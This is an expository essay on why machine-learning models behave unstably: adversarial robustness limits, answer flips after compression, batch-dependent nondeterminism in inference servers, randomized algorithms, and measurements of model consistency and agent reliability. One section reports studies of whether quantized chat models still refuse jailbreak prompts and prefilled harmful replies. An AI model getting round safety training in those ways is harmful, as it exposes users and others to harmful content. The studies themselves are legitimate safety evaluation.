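Enough parameters make a stable model possible, but training still has to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered four possible explanations for why every known classifier is vulnerable to small changes: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. People seem to recognise images robustly, which counts against the first explanation.

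Lack of data is also an unlikely explanation. Suppose a designer has a list of 2^100 possible classifiers, one of which never fails under small attacks. A few thousand examples are probably enough to identify one that fails less than 10 per cent of the time, because each example helps rule out bad candidates. But checking every candidate, at a billion per second, would take about 40 trillion years.

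A more efficient method might not have to check them all. Bubeck and colleagues therefore constructed a task on which a large family of methods must fail. A simple weighted sum of the inputs classifies undisturbed examples well, and an efficient program can learn it. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples provides enough information to identify it. But a method that learns only from averages over the data, as most standard training methods do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to find it.

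It is as if every forged banknote had a misplaced dot and a faint pattern running through thousands of fibres. The dot is easy for a clerk to learn to spot, but also easy for a forger to correct. The pattern would be a much safer test, but averaging over the notes does not reveal it, and a direct search would take far too long.

Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient methods, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In the paper's new task, the robust classifier could tolerate changes about as large as the examples themselves, but was still infeasible to learn.

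This directly links limited computation to unstable behaviour, but the limit applies to training, and a robust classifier might need very little computation to run once somebody had found it. The tasks are also artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions is like them. Limits on computation affect attackers too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) shows that some systems can have guarantees against an attacker with limited computation that would be impossible against an unlimited one.

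### Shrinking a language model

Engineers often shrink a finished language model to fit on a laptop or phone, which allows a direct comparison between the large model and its smaller copy. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A typical model uses 16 bits per parameter, and a 4-bit copy rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels. Pruning removes parameters or whole layers. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

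Average accuracy can hide the effects. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. Its compressed copy gets five of those wrong but gets five others right, so it also scores 75, although ten answers have flipped. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed counting such flips. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, did so for several models, using tests of factual knowledge (MMLU) and physical common sense (PIQA). These are some of their results for a simple 4-bit format:

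| Model | Test | Original accuracy | 4-bit accuracy | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 32.1% | 32.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIQA | 77.3% | 77.2% | 4.1% |
| Teuken-7B | PIQA | 68.9% | 68.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 33.5% | 31.9% | 6.1% |

Compression reduced Llama's memory use from 14.8 to 5.5 gigabytes. A format that keeps more bits for the most sensitive parts needed 5.7 gigabytes and flipped only 2.5 to 2.7 per cent of the answers. The rate is similar for models that read images. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit compression changed 2.9 per cent of answers about images (265 of 9,000), with almost no effect on accuracy.

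A model can have a low flip rate and still be useless. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the two smallest models in the study by Qamar and colleagues, with one and two billion parameters, answered "true" every time. They scored 62.2 per cent because that was the share of true statements, and none of their answers flipped, even at 2 bits.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined individual tokens instead of final answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals, and found that the share of positions where the most probable token changed was nearly equal to the average share of probability that had moved between tokens. If compression moves an average of 5 per cent of the probability, for example, the most probable token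 changes at about 5 per cent of positions. Rounding the parameters to 2 bits changed it at 94 to 100 per cent of positions.

An engineer can use this rule to forecast how many choices will change, but not how much harm the changes will do. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same number of tokens on a set of mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

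These flips show that small changes to a model's parameters alter some of its answers, which is only one kind of instability. They don't show that the smaller copy is more sensitive to changes in its input or less consistent when asked the same thing twice. Identical runs can also differ because of rounding errors, but that is a separate cause. A compressed model can be as repeatable as the original. The practical problem is that tests of the original no longer exactly describe the model people use.

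### Rare cases and reasoning

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested three language models and 11 methods of compression, and found that the models lost a larger share of what they had known about famous subjects than about obscure ones. The original models knew many more facts about famous subjects, and under mild compression this gap remained. For instance, if a model knows 50 of 100 famous facts and 20 of 100 obscure ones, and then forgets ten of the first group and two of the second, it loses a fifth of its famous facts but only a tenth of its obscure ones. Early studies of image classifiers, by contrast, found that compression did most damage on rare examples, which might suggest that a language model would forget obscure facts first.

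Wu and colleagues found other changes that an average would hide. Compressed models were often still confident when they got questions wrong that they had answered correctly before compression, so users can't rely on low confidence as a warning. Overall scores for social stereotyping sometimes stayed the same while preferences about particular groups moved in opposite directions. The damage also varied between models. Removing a quarter of the layers cut Llama's accuracy on factual questions from 26.0 to 2.3 per cent, whereas two other models still scored about 14 per cent.

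Compression seems to harm skills that need several steps more than recall of stored facts. In *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of pruning, quantization and distillation, one pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 84 per cent of the original's performance on knowledge tests but only 40 per cent on reasoning tests. Quantized versions kept over 97 per cent on knowledge tests, though they too were weaker on hard reasoning and in some languages.

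Distilled models differ from their teachers in less obvious ways. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students never agreed completely with their teachers, even when the two were the same size. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that when behaviour does carry over, the teacher's mistakes carry over disproportionately. The law of robustness also applies to distilled models. Bubeck and Sellke proved that starting from a larger network can improve a small one's trade-off between size and sensitivity by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the larger network's size.

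### Safety training after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and usually test the full-size version. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether the refusals survive in compressed 4-bit copies of three small models. On 400 prompts designed to get around safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits, but the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests worded like attacks. In another test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, and Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 18.0 per cent of cases at full precision and 24.2 per cent at 4 bits. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

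Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These raised the refusal rate in some trials and lowered it in others, but the average hardly changed. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the change, and halving them roughly halved its size. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding. A different 4-bit format had no significant effect on either Llama or Qwen. A developer can't infer the change in refusal rate from the number of bits, but can measure it by testing each copy against the original.

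An average over several models can also hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models refused, on average, 18.6 per cent of 250 harmless requests at full precision and 19.1 per cent at 4 bits. But the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

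With 8 bits per parameter, neither study found a significant change in the refusal rate, but individual replies did change. In Kaya's test with supplied opening words, 65 to 93 per cent of the 8-bit replies differed in wording from the originals, and the verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts. The verdict changed about equally often in each direction. Mild compression therefore made output prediction less reliable, while a statistical prediction still held.

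### Large models and changes of wording

Large models can also be sensitive to small changes in wording, so small size cannot be the whole cause of instability. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters, scored 9.4 per cent on a set of tasks with the worst wording of the instructions and about 55 per cent with the best.

Part of such a gap may come from the scoring. A scoring program that accepts only "Paris" may mark "The capital is Paris" as wrong, so a new wording that encourages full sentences will seem to make the model worse. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 ways of presenting the questions. It concluded that rigid scoring caused much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies, and that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed.

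Some sensitivity still seems real. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews studies in which larger models were less affected by rewording than smaller ones, but even strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording. It was often impossible to predict which wording that would be.

The law of robustness doesn't rule this out, because it gives only the minimum number of parameters a model needs to be stable. Training can still produce an unstable model that has enough parameters. Whether a model counts as large also depends on how much data it was trained on. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 is small by this standard, because it was trained on about two trillion tokens, nearly 30 per parameter. But the law covers only models that fit the noise in their training data, and a language model trained on most of its text only once reproduces little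 of it exactly. The law therefore can't show how much of Llama 2's sensitivity to wording a larger model would have avoided.

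## Randomness from efficient computing

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the model hasn't changed. Usually this is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove the randomness. But the answers still vary, because the hardware runs fastest when it can add numbers in different orders.

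### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects what it loses. Horace He, an engineer at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gave an example with three numbers in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025:

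(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 10²⁰ uses up all the available digits, so the 0.1 disappears. Horace He also added eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The order changes because a server groups requests from different users into batches, and the size of a batch affects how a graphics chip (GPU) divides the additions among its cores. If the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for one part of the output. If it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so fast routines split a single sum among several cores and then combine the partial results.

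Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. One core working from left to right gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 every time. If two cores take two numbers each, the first gets 1,000 and the second gets 8. Their total of 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

A language model server can answer the same request differently because the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, which no single user can see or control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests, it would return exactly the same answers. Horace He showed that the differences do not come from a race between cores, a common explanation in which the total depends on which core finishes first. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result every time, and the computation of the next token normally contains no step where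 such a race could matter.

The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. If one has a probability of 30.001 per cent and the other 30.000 per cent, a small error can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, so every later token can change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when models reason in writing, such differences can change their chains of thought and affect their accuracy. Changing the number or type of GPUs can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

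### One prompt, a thousand times

To measure the variation, Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 answers went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 992 diverged from one another later.

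Batch-invariant routines fixed this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For example, a standard routine processing 1,000 earlier tokens might divide them into four parts of 250 to keep four cores busy, but into a different number of parts when the server has more requests. The batch-invariant routine always uses parts of 256 tokens, with a shorter one at the end. With these routines in place of the standard ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

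The repeatable routines were also slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention routine took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. Horace He had not put much effort into making the new routines fast.

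### What repeatability costs now

Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which builds on the Thinking Machines routines. Later researchers found that such modes could slow down a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that one user who needs a repeatable answer slows down everyone in the same batch. It proposes generating tokens with the fast routines, checking them with a fixed order of addition, and redoing any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) instead fills batches up to a standard shape, because most fast routines give the same result for a request wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape.

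In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the method with the lowest overhead among those measured in detail. They noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the software chooses a different routine, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. It is hard to tell from the code which choices give identical results. Two settings of an attention routine gave different results for 31 of 32 probabilities, while 18 settings of another routine all agreed exactly. Trying all 18,472 configurations of the attention routine would have taken almost five days on a machine with four GPUs.

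Detent avoids this by analysing the program that makes the choices and fixing the few values through which the batch can affect those choices. Fixing three of 8,076 values was enough for the attention routine in Llama-3.1-70B. The table compares the overheads, but only roughly, because the tests used different models and traffic.

| Source | Method | Cost compared with standard software |
|---|---|---|
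| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Batch-invariant routines | 1.6 times the running time |
| *LLM-42*, January 2026 | Batch-invariant routines, needed by one request in a batch | 56% fewer tokens per second for the whole batch |
| *CoRun*, August 2026 | Batch-invariant routines | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
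| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

The low figures for Detent depend on tuning it for the expected traffic. With settings tuned for a different kind of work, it can take about four times as long. Its answers are repeatable only if the engineers keep the same hardware, software version and settings.

It is less clear how completely the built-in modes prevent mismatches. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both still produced them in tests that varied, for example, whether the server processed a prompt in one piece or several, or whether it reused saved work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Xin and colleagues, by contrast, classify both modes as batch-invariant. *Vosti* also presents its own system, which was designed and verified to be deterministic and runs about as fast as ordinary software when most of the work is producing output.

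Companies have a reason to pay for repeatability even if users don't ask for it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. This works best if the training software calculates the same token probabilities as the software that generated the answers. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard settings, the two agreed exactly for only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of tokens. In an experiment by Horace He, the mismatch caused the model's scores to collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two agreed exactly or when a statistical correction allowed for the mismatch. According to *Vosti*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used batch-invariant routines to train its V4 model.

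With well-tuned software, removing this source of randomness makes each token take between 4 and 17 per cent longer. A limited budget therefore gives an operator a reason to accept varying answers, but the operator can still avoid them.

### Sampling in place of exhaustive work

The randomness in a language model server is a side effect of making it run fast. Other programs use randomness on purpose, because examining a random sample can take far less work than examining everything.

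Suppose a library has scanned 100 million pages and wants to know what share of them are blank. If it checks 50,000 pages chosen at random, its estimate will be within one percentage point of the truth with at least 99.99 per cent probability. The same sample size would be enough for a billion pages. To be certain of the same accuracy, the library would have to check 98 million of its 100 million pages, because if it left any more unchecked, all of those might be blank or none of them might be.

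Random checks can also verify a long calculation. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way of testing whether a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B. The method picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. The two always match if C is correct, but differ for at least half of the possible columns if it is wrong. Twenty independent checks therefore miss an error less than once in a million times. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, those 20 checks take about 6 billion multiplications, while recalculating the product the usual way takes a trillion.

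Freivalds' check can accept a false product, but it never rejects a correct one. A program that makes random choices can therefore be certain to avoid one kind of error, and the probability of its other errors can have a bound that holds for every input. Many deterministic heuristics offer weaker guarantees.

Such programs don't need true randomness. They usually take their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Running the program again with the same seed gives the same result, with no loss of speed. Xin and colleagues used fixed seeds to exactly reproduce randomly sampled answers from Llama-3.1-70B.

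A fixed seed weakens the guarantee. If the scanning contractor knows which 50,000 pages the library will check, it can scan those pages properly and leave the rest blank. The library can prevent this by keeping the seed secret until the work is finished, so that the contractor can't predict the sample but an auditor can later repeat the check.

### Derandomization and L = BPL

Derandomization means replacing a program's random choices with fixed ones without losing its guarantee. A standard technique makes the choices one at a time, always picking an option that does not lower the expected result.

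For example, a teacher wants to divide a class between two rooms so that children who quarrel are apart. Tossing a coin for each child separates half of the quarrelling pairs on average. If the pairs are Anna and Ben, Anna and Carl, Ben and Carl, and Carl and Dora, the expected number of separated pairs is 2. The teacher can instead place the children one at a time, choosing the room that gives the higher expected number if the remaining children were placed by coin toss. After placing Anna, she puts Ben in the other room, which raises the expected number to 2.5. It stays at 2.5 wherever she puts Carl, and rises to 3 when she puts Dora in a different room from him. This method always separates at least half the pairs. *Temporal Exploration and Rendezvous via Weisfeiler-Leman Colorings* (2026) uses the same technique to turn a randomised route through a changing network into a fixed route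 with the same guarantee.

Some problems took decades to derandomize. One was matching two groups, such as applicants and jobs, very quickly by using many processors at once. Researchers had long known how to do this with random choices, and in June 2026 Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf found a deterministic method. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, calls finding such a method a central problem that had been open since the 1980s.

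In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of a much more general result, L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with working memory proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. The input doesn't count as working memory, because the program can read it but not write on it. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so the program has room for a few numbers that each mark a place in the input. BPL is the corresponding class for programs that can also use random bits. These programs must finish within a number of steps that is some fixed power of n, and give the right answer with probability at least two thirds.

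A visitor to a maze can use such a program to find out whether she can reach the exit. At each junction she picks a corridor at random, remembering only where she is and how many steps she has taken. If the exit is reachable, she will very probably find it after enough steps. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a deterministic method that also needs only logarithmic memory, provided that every corridor can be walked in both directions. L = BPL extends this to every problem that a coin-tossing program can solve with so little memory.

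Earlier deterministic methods for the whole class needed more memory. *Simulating Space Bounded Read-$k$ PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs* (2026) describes one that runs the program with every possible seed of a pseudorandom generator designed for it, which takes memory proportional to (log n)². For a million-bit input, that is 400 units instead of 20. In BPL, a program reads each coin toss once and has to store any it will use again. The paper proves that letting a program read each toss a fixed number of times adds no power either.

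Aaronson wrote that researchers had never seriously doubted that L = BPL. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof later in October.

### What the theorem leaves open about speed

L = BPL is a theorem about how memory grows with the input, and a modest increase in memory can allow an enormous increase in running time. A deterministic program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so the running time of one that halts is limited by the number of states it can be in. That number doubles with every extra bit of memory. With 30 bits there are about a billion states, and a fast computer could go through them all in a second. With 100 bits, it would need about 40 trillion years. For an input of 1,000 bits, 30 and 100 are both small multiples of log n, so the theorem allows a deterministic program to use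 100 bits of memory where a randomised one used 30.

The corresponding conjecture about time, P = BPP, is that any problem a coin-tossing program can solve efficiently can also be solved efficiently by a deterministic one. L = BPL doesn't settle it. Even a proof of P = BPP might make little difference to the library. Complexity theorists would call checking all 100 million pages efficient, because the time it takes is proportional to the number of pages, but it is still 2,000 times as much work as checking the sample.

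OpenAI's October release also contained new methods that rely on randomness, including one that Aaronson lists for approximately counting the ways to pair up all the points in a network. Fortnow (2026) reports in *OpenAI Math* that it also included a deterministic method for factoring polynomials over prime fields. Efficient randomised methods for that task had existed for decades.

Limited memory therefore doesn't force a machine to behave randomly, at least in theory. Limited time gives designers a good practical reason to use sampling, but they can bound the probability of error and record the seed.

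### Repeatable answers and predictable ones

When a server uses batch-invariant routines, anyone who has run a prompt on it once knows exactly what it will answer the next time. This helps with finding faults and lets an outsider check an answer by rerunning the prompt. However, the earlier run does not show how the server will answer a new prompt, even one that differs by a single word.

Repeatability doesn't make the answers more accurate either. If rounding determines whether an answer is right, a repeatable server may give the wrong answer every time, which turns variance into bias. Users can then no longer discover this sensitivity to rounding by asking again, although the token probabilities could still reveal a near tie.

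A server whose exact output varies between runs can still be quite predictable in other ways. A single forecast of the exact text, used for all 1,000 answers about Feynman, could have been right at most 78 times, but a forecast that each answer would give his correct date of birth and place his birth in New York would have been right every time.

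## How consistent current models are, and how well their success can be forecast

A language model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, because the software usually draws tokens at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic studied how much of models' error comes from this variation and how much from making the same mistake every time.

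The title refers to an idea from a blog post by one of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who suggested that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence grows. He pointed out that people are intelligent but often have conflicting and changing aims. Many warnings about AI assume instead that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal consistently. His evidence included a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey recorded only people's opinions, so the team turned to measurements.

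### How the study measured inconsistency

Hägele and colleagues calculated each model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance)

The sums cover all the questions in a test. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model many times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead ran each finished model at least 30 times on every question.

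Their tests included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (bugs in real software) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. For GPQA and MMLU, they tried each question with ten sets of example questions before it, running the model three times with each set. The variance in these two tests therefore includes sensitivity to the examples as well as random sampling.

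The measure is easiest to understand in the coding test, where short programs called unit tests check whether the model has repaired the software. If a share q of the runs pass a unit test, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q):

| Runs that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
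| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single unit test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. Over the whole benchmark, it is the probability that a second run passes a unit test that the first run failed, so a high value means that trying again often helps.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly calculated bias and variance from the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average probabilities, and variance is the average distance between those average probabilities and the probabilities in each run. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Other versions of the two measures gave similar results.

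### Reasoning length and model size

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in nearly all of these tests. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the rise. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer-than-median runs with shorter ones on the same question. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

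This comparison holds difficulty constant, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A run may become long because the model has already taken an unusual approach. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Allowing more computation therefore did not do the harm that the comparison of long and short runs might suggest.

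The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The team sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model it tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

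### Models trained to walk downhill

To study size in a simpler setting, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley. The height of the valley at point x is

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A describes how sharply the valley curves. This valley has four dimensions and curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so it resembles a long, narrow gorge. The program walks towards the bottom in short steps of equal length. The team recorded 20,000 of its walks, each with 4,096 steps, and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to write the next step as a string of digits. Each network then made 4,096 walks of its own from different starting points, using its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

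Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

However, the networks in this experiment always chose the most probable token, so walking again from the same starting point would have produced the same path. The variance came from differences between starting points. Anyone with a copy of the network could have predicted each walk by running it, so the result is evidence that the remaining errors depend on circumstances rather than chance.

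### Criticism and a second look at the data

The most detailed early criticism was a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. It objected that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely "incoherent" even though it hardly ever made an error. It also argued that the results on model size were mixed at best. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. In the valley experiment, the small networks' bias came from a lack of skill, so it provides little evidence about an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. The post concluded that experiments like these could not support claims about superintelligent machines.

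A co-author replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The paper's current version calls the measure "error-incoherence" throughout. The objection to the definition is correct, and it matters for forecasting too, because someone who knows only the share of error that comes from variance doesn't know how often the model fails.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argued that even a perfectly coherent agent may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another language model sort the answers into incompatible positions. If a share pₖ of the answers take position k, the effective number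 of positions is

e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The number of positions is counted as one if all 20 answers agree and two if they split evenly between two positions. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 1.06. All 20 answers took the same position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. Models with extra training on a narrow set of bad examples were much less consistent. One of these, which had learned to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was when Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself.

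Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. Both results can be true of the same models. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.05 for each. The larger model varies half as much, so it is the better choice for a user who wants consistent answers. But its error-incoherence is higher, at 50 per cent instead of 25, because its squared bias is only a sixth of the small model's.

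### What averaging buys

Extra computation can reduce variance directly. If a user averages k independent runs, the expected error is

bias² + variance / k

For the system whose estimates of the beads in a jar had a squared bias of 36 and a variance of 64, the formula gives:

| Runs averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 52 |
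| 16 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 64 | 36 | 1 | 37 |

Averaging four runs removes nearly half the error, while going from 16 runs to 64 removes very little. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the formula with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. When they averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. They noted that averaging is impractical for most actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo what it has done and try again.

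When answers are separate options, users can instead run the model several times and take a vote. This helps if the correct answer is the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer in 40 per cent of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60 per cent, a vote among 101 runs will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. In this case, the extra computation makes the model's answer easier to predict but less likely to be correct.

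Reasoning makes this kind of shared error more common among the mistakes that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA's hardest questions, the probability of a match rose from 61 to 74 per cent.

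But reasoning also made mistakes rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time fell from 37 to 14 per cent. On mathematics problems like those used to tune the methods, the two effects roughly cancelled out for voting, and a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Althoubi's result doesn't contradict the finding about long and short runs, since those runs all had reasoning switched on.

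### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

Small error rates matter more when an agent has to take many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent and any failure ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. If p is 0.99, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. The outcome is hardest to predict at 69 steps, where success and failure are about equally likely. At 500 steps the probability of success is below 1 per cent, so a forecast of failure will almost always be right.

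The model is a useful warning, but real agents depart from it in at least two ways. One is that they can correct errors. If a check catches nine out of ten failed steps and the agent repeats the ones caught, the rate of uncorrected failures falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent per step, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that writes software can often catch errors by running tests, but it may be unable to undo some mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files.

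Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each and makes 100 errors, an error in 1 per cent of steps. If the errors are independent, about 37 tasks will have no errors. If all 100 errors fall in five tasks, the other 95 will succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes ways to measure how reliable agents are on long tasks, assumes that clustering is normal because a confused agent tends to stay confused. In that case, a user who stops the agent at the first sign of confusion can avoid many of the later errors.

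METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has collected the best-known data on long tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it, and defines an agent's time horizon as the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted the data well. With a constant risk, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 19-minute tasks. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

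*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the curve of success rate against task length can't show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10 per cent risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 60 per cent. The agent completes 65 per cent of one-hour tasks and 48.5 per cent of two-hour tasks. The risk appears to drop from 35 per cent in the first hour to 25 per cent in the second because the easier tasks make up more of the successes as the length increases.

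According to an analysis that Zhao cites, when an agent attempted the same METR task repeatedly, all its runs had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Whether an agent succeeds thus depends heavily on the task, and one attempt is a good guide to the next. This makes success easier to forecast, but it also means that retrying a failed task is less likely to succeed than it would be if the runs were independent.

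Zhao also tested whether a step is equally difficult in a longer task. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the model had to read for the longer task. An engineer who measures 99 per cent reliability on short tasks therefore can't assume the same figure for long ones.

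### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. They collected 136 families of four closely related prompts, including one that asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran 18 models six times on each prompt and estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

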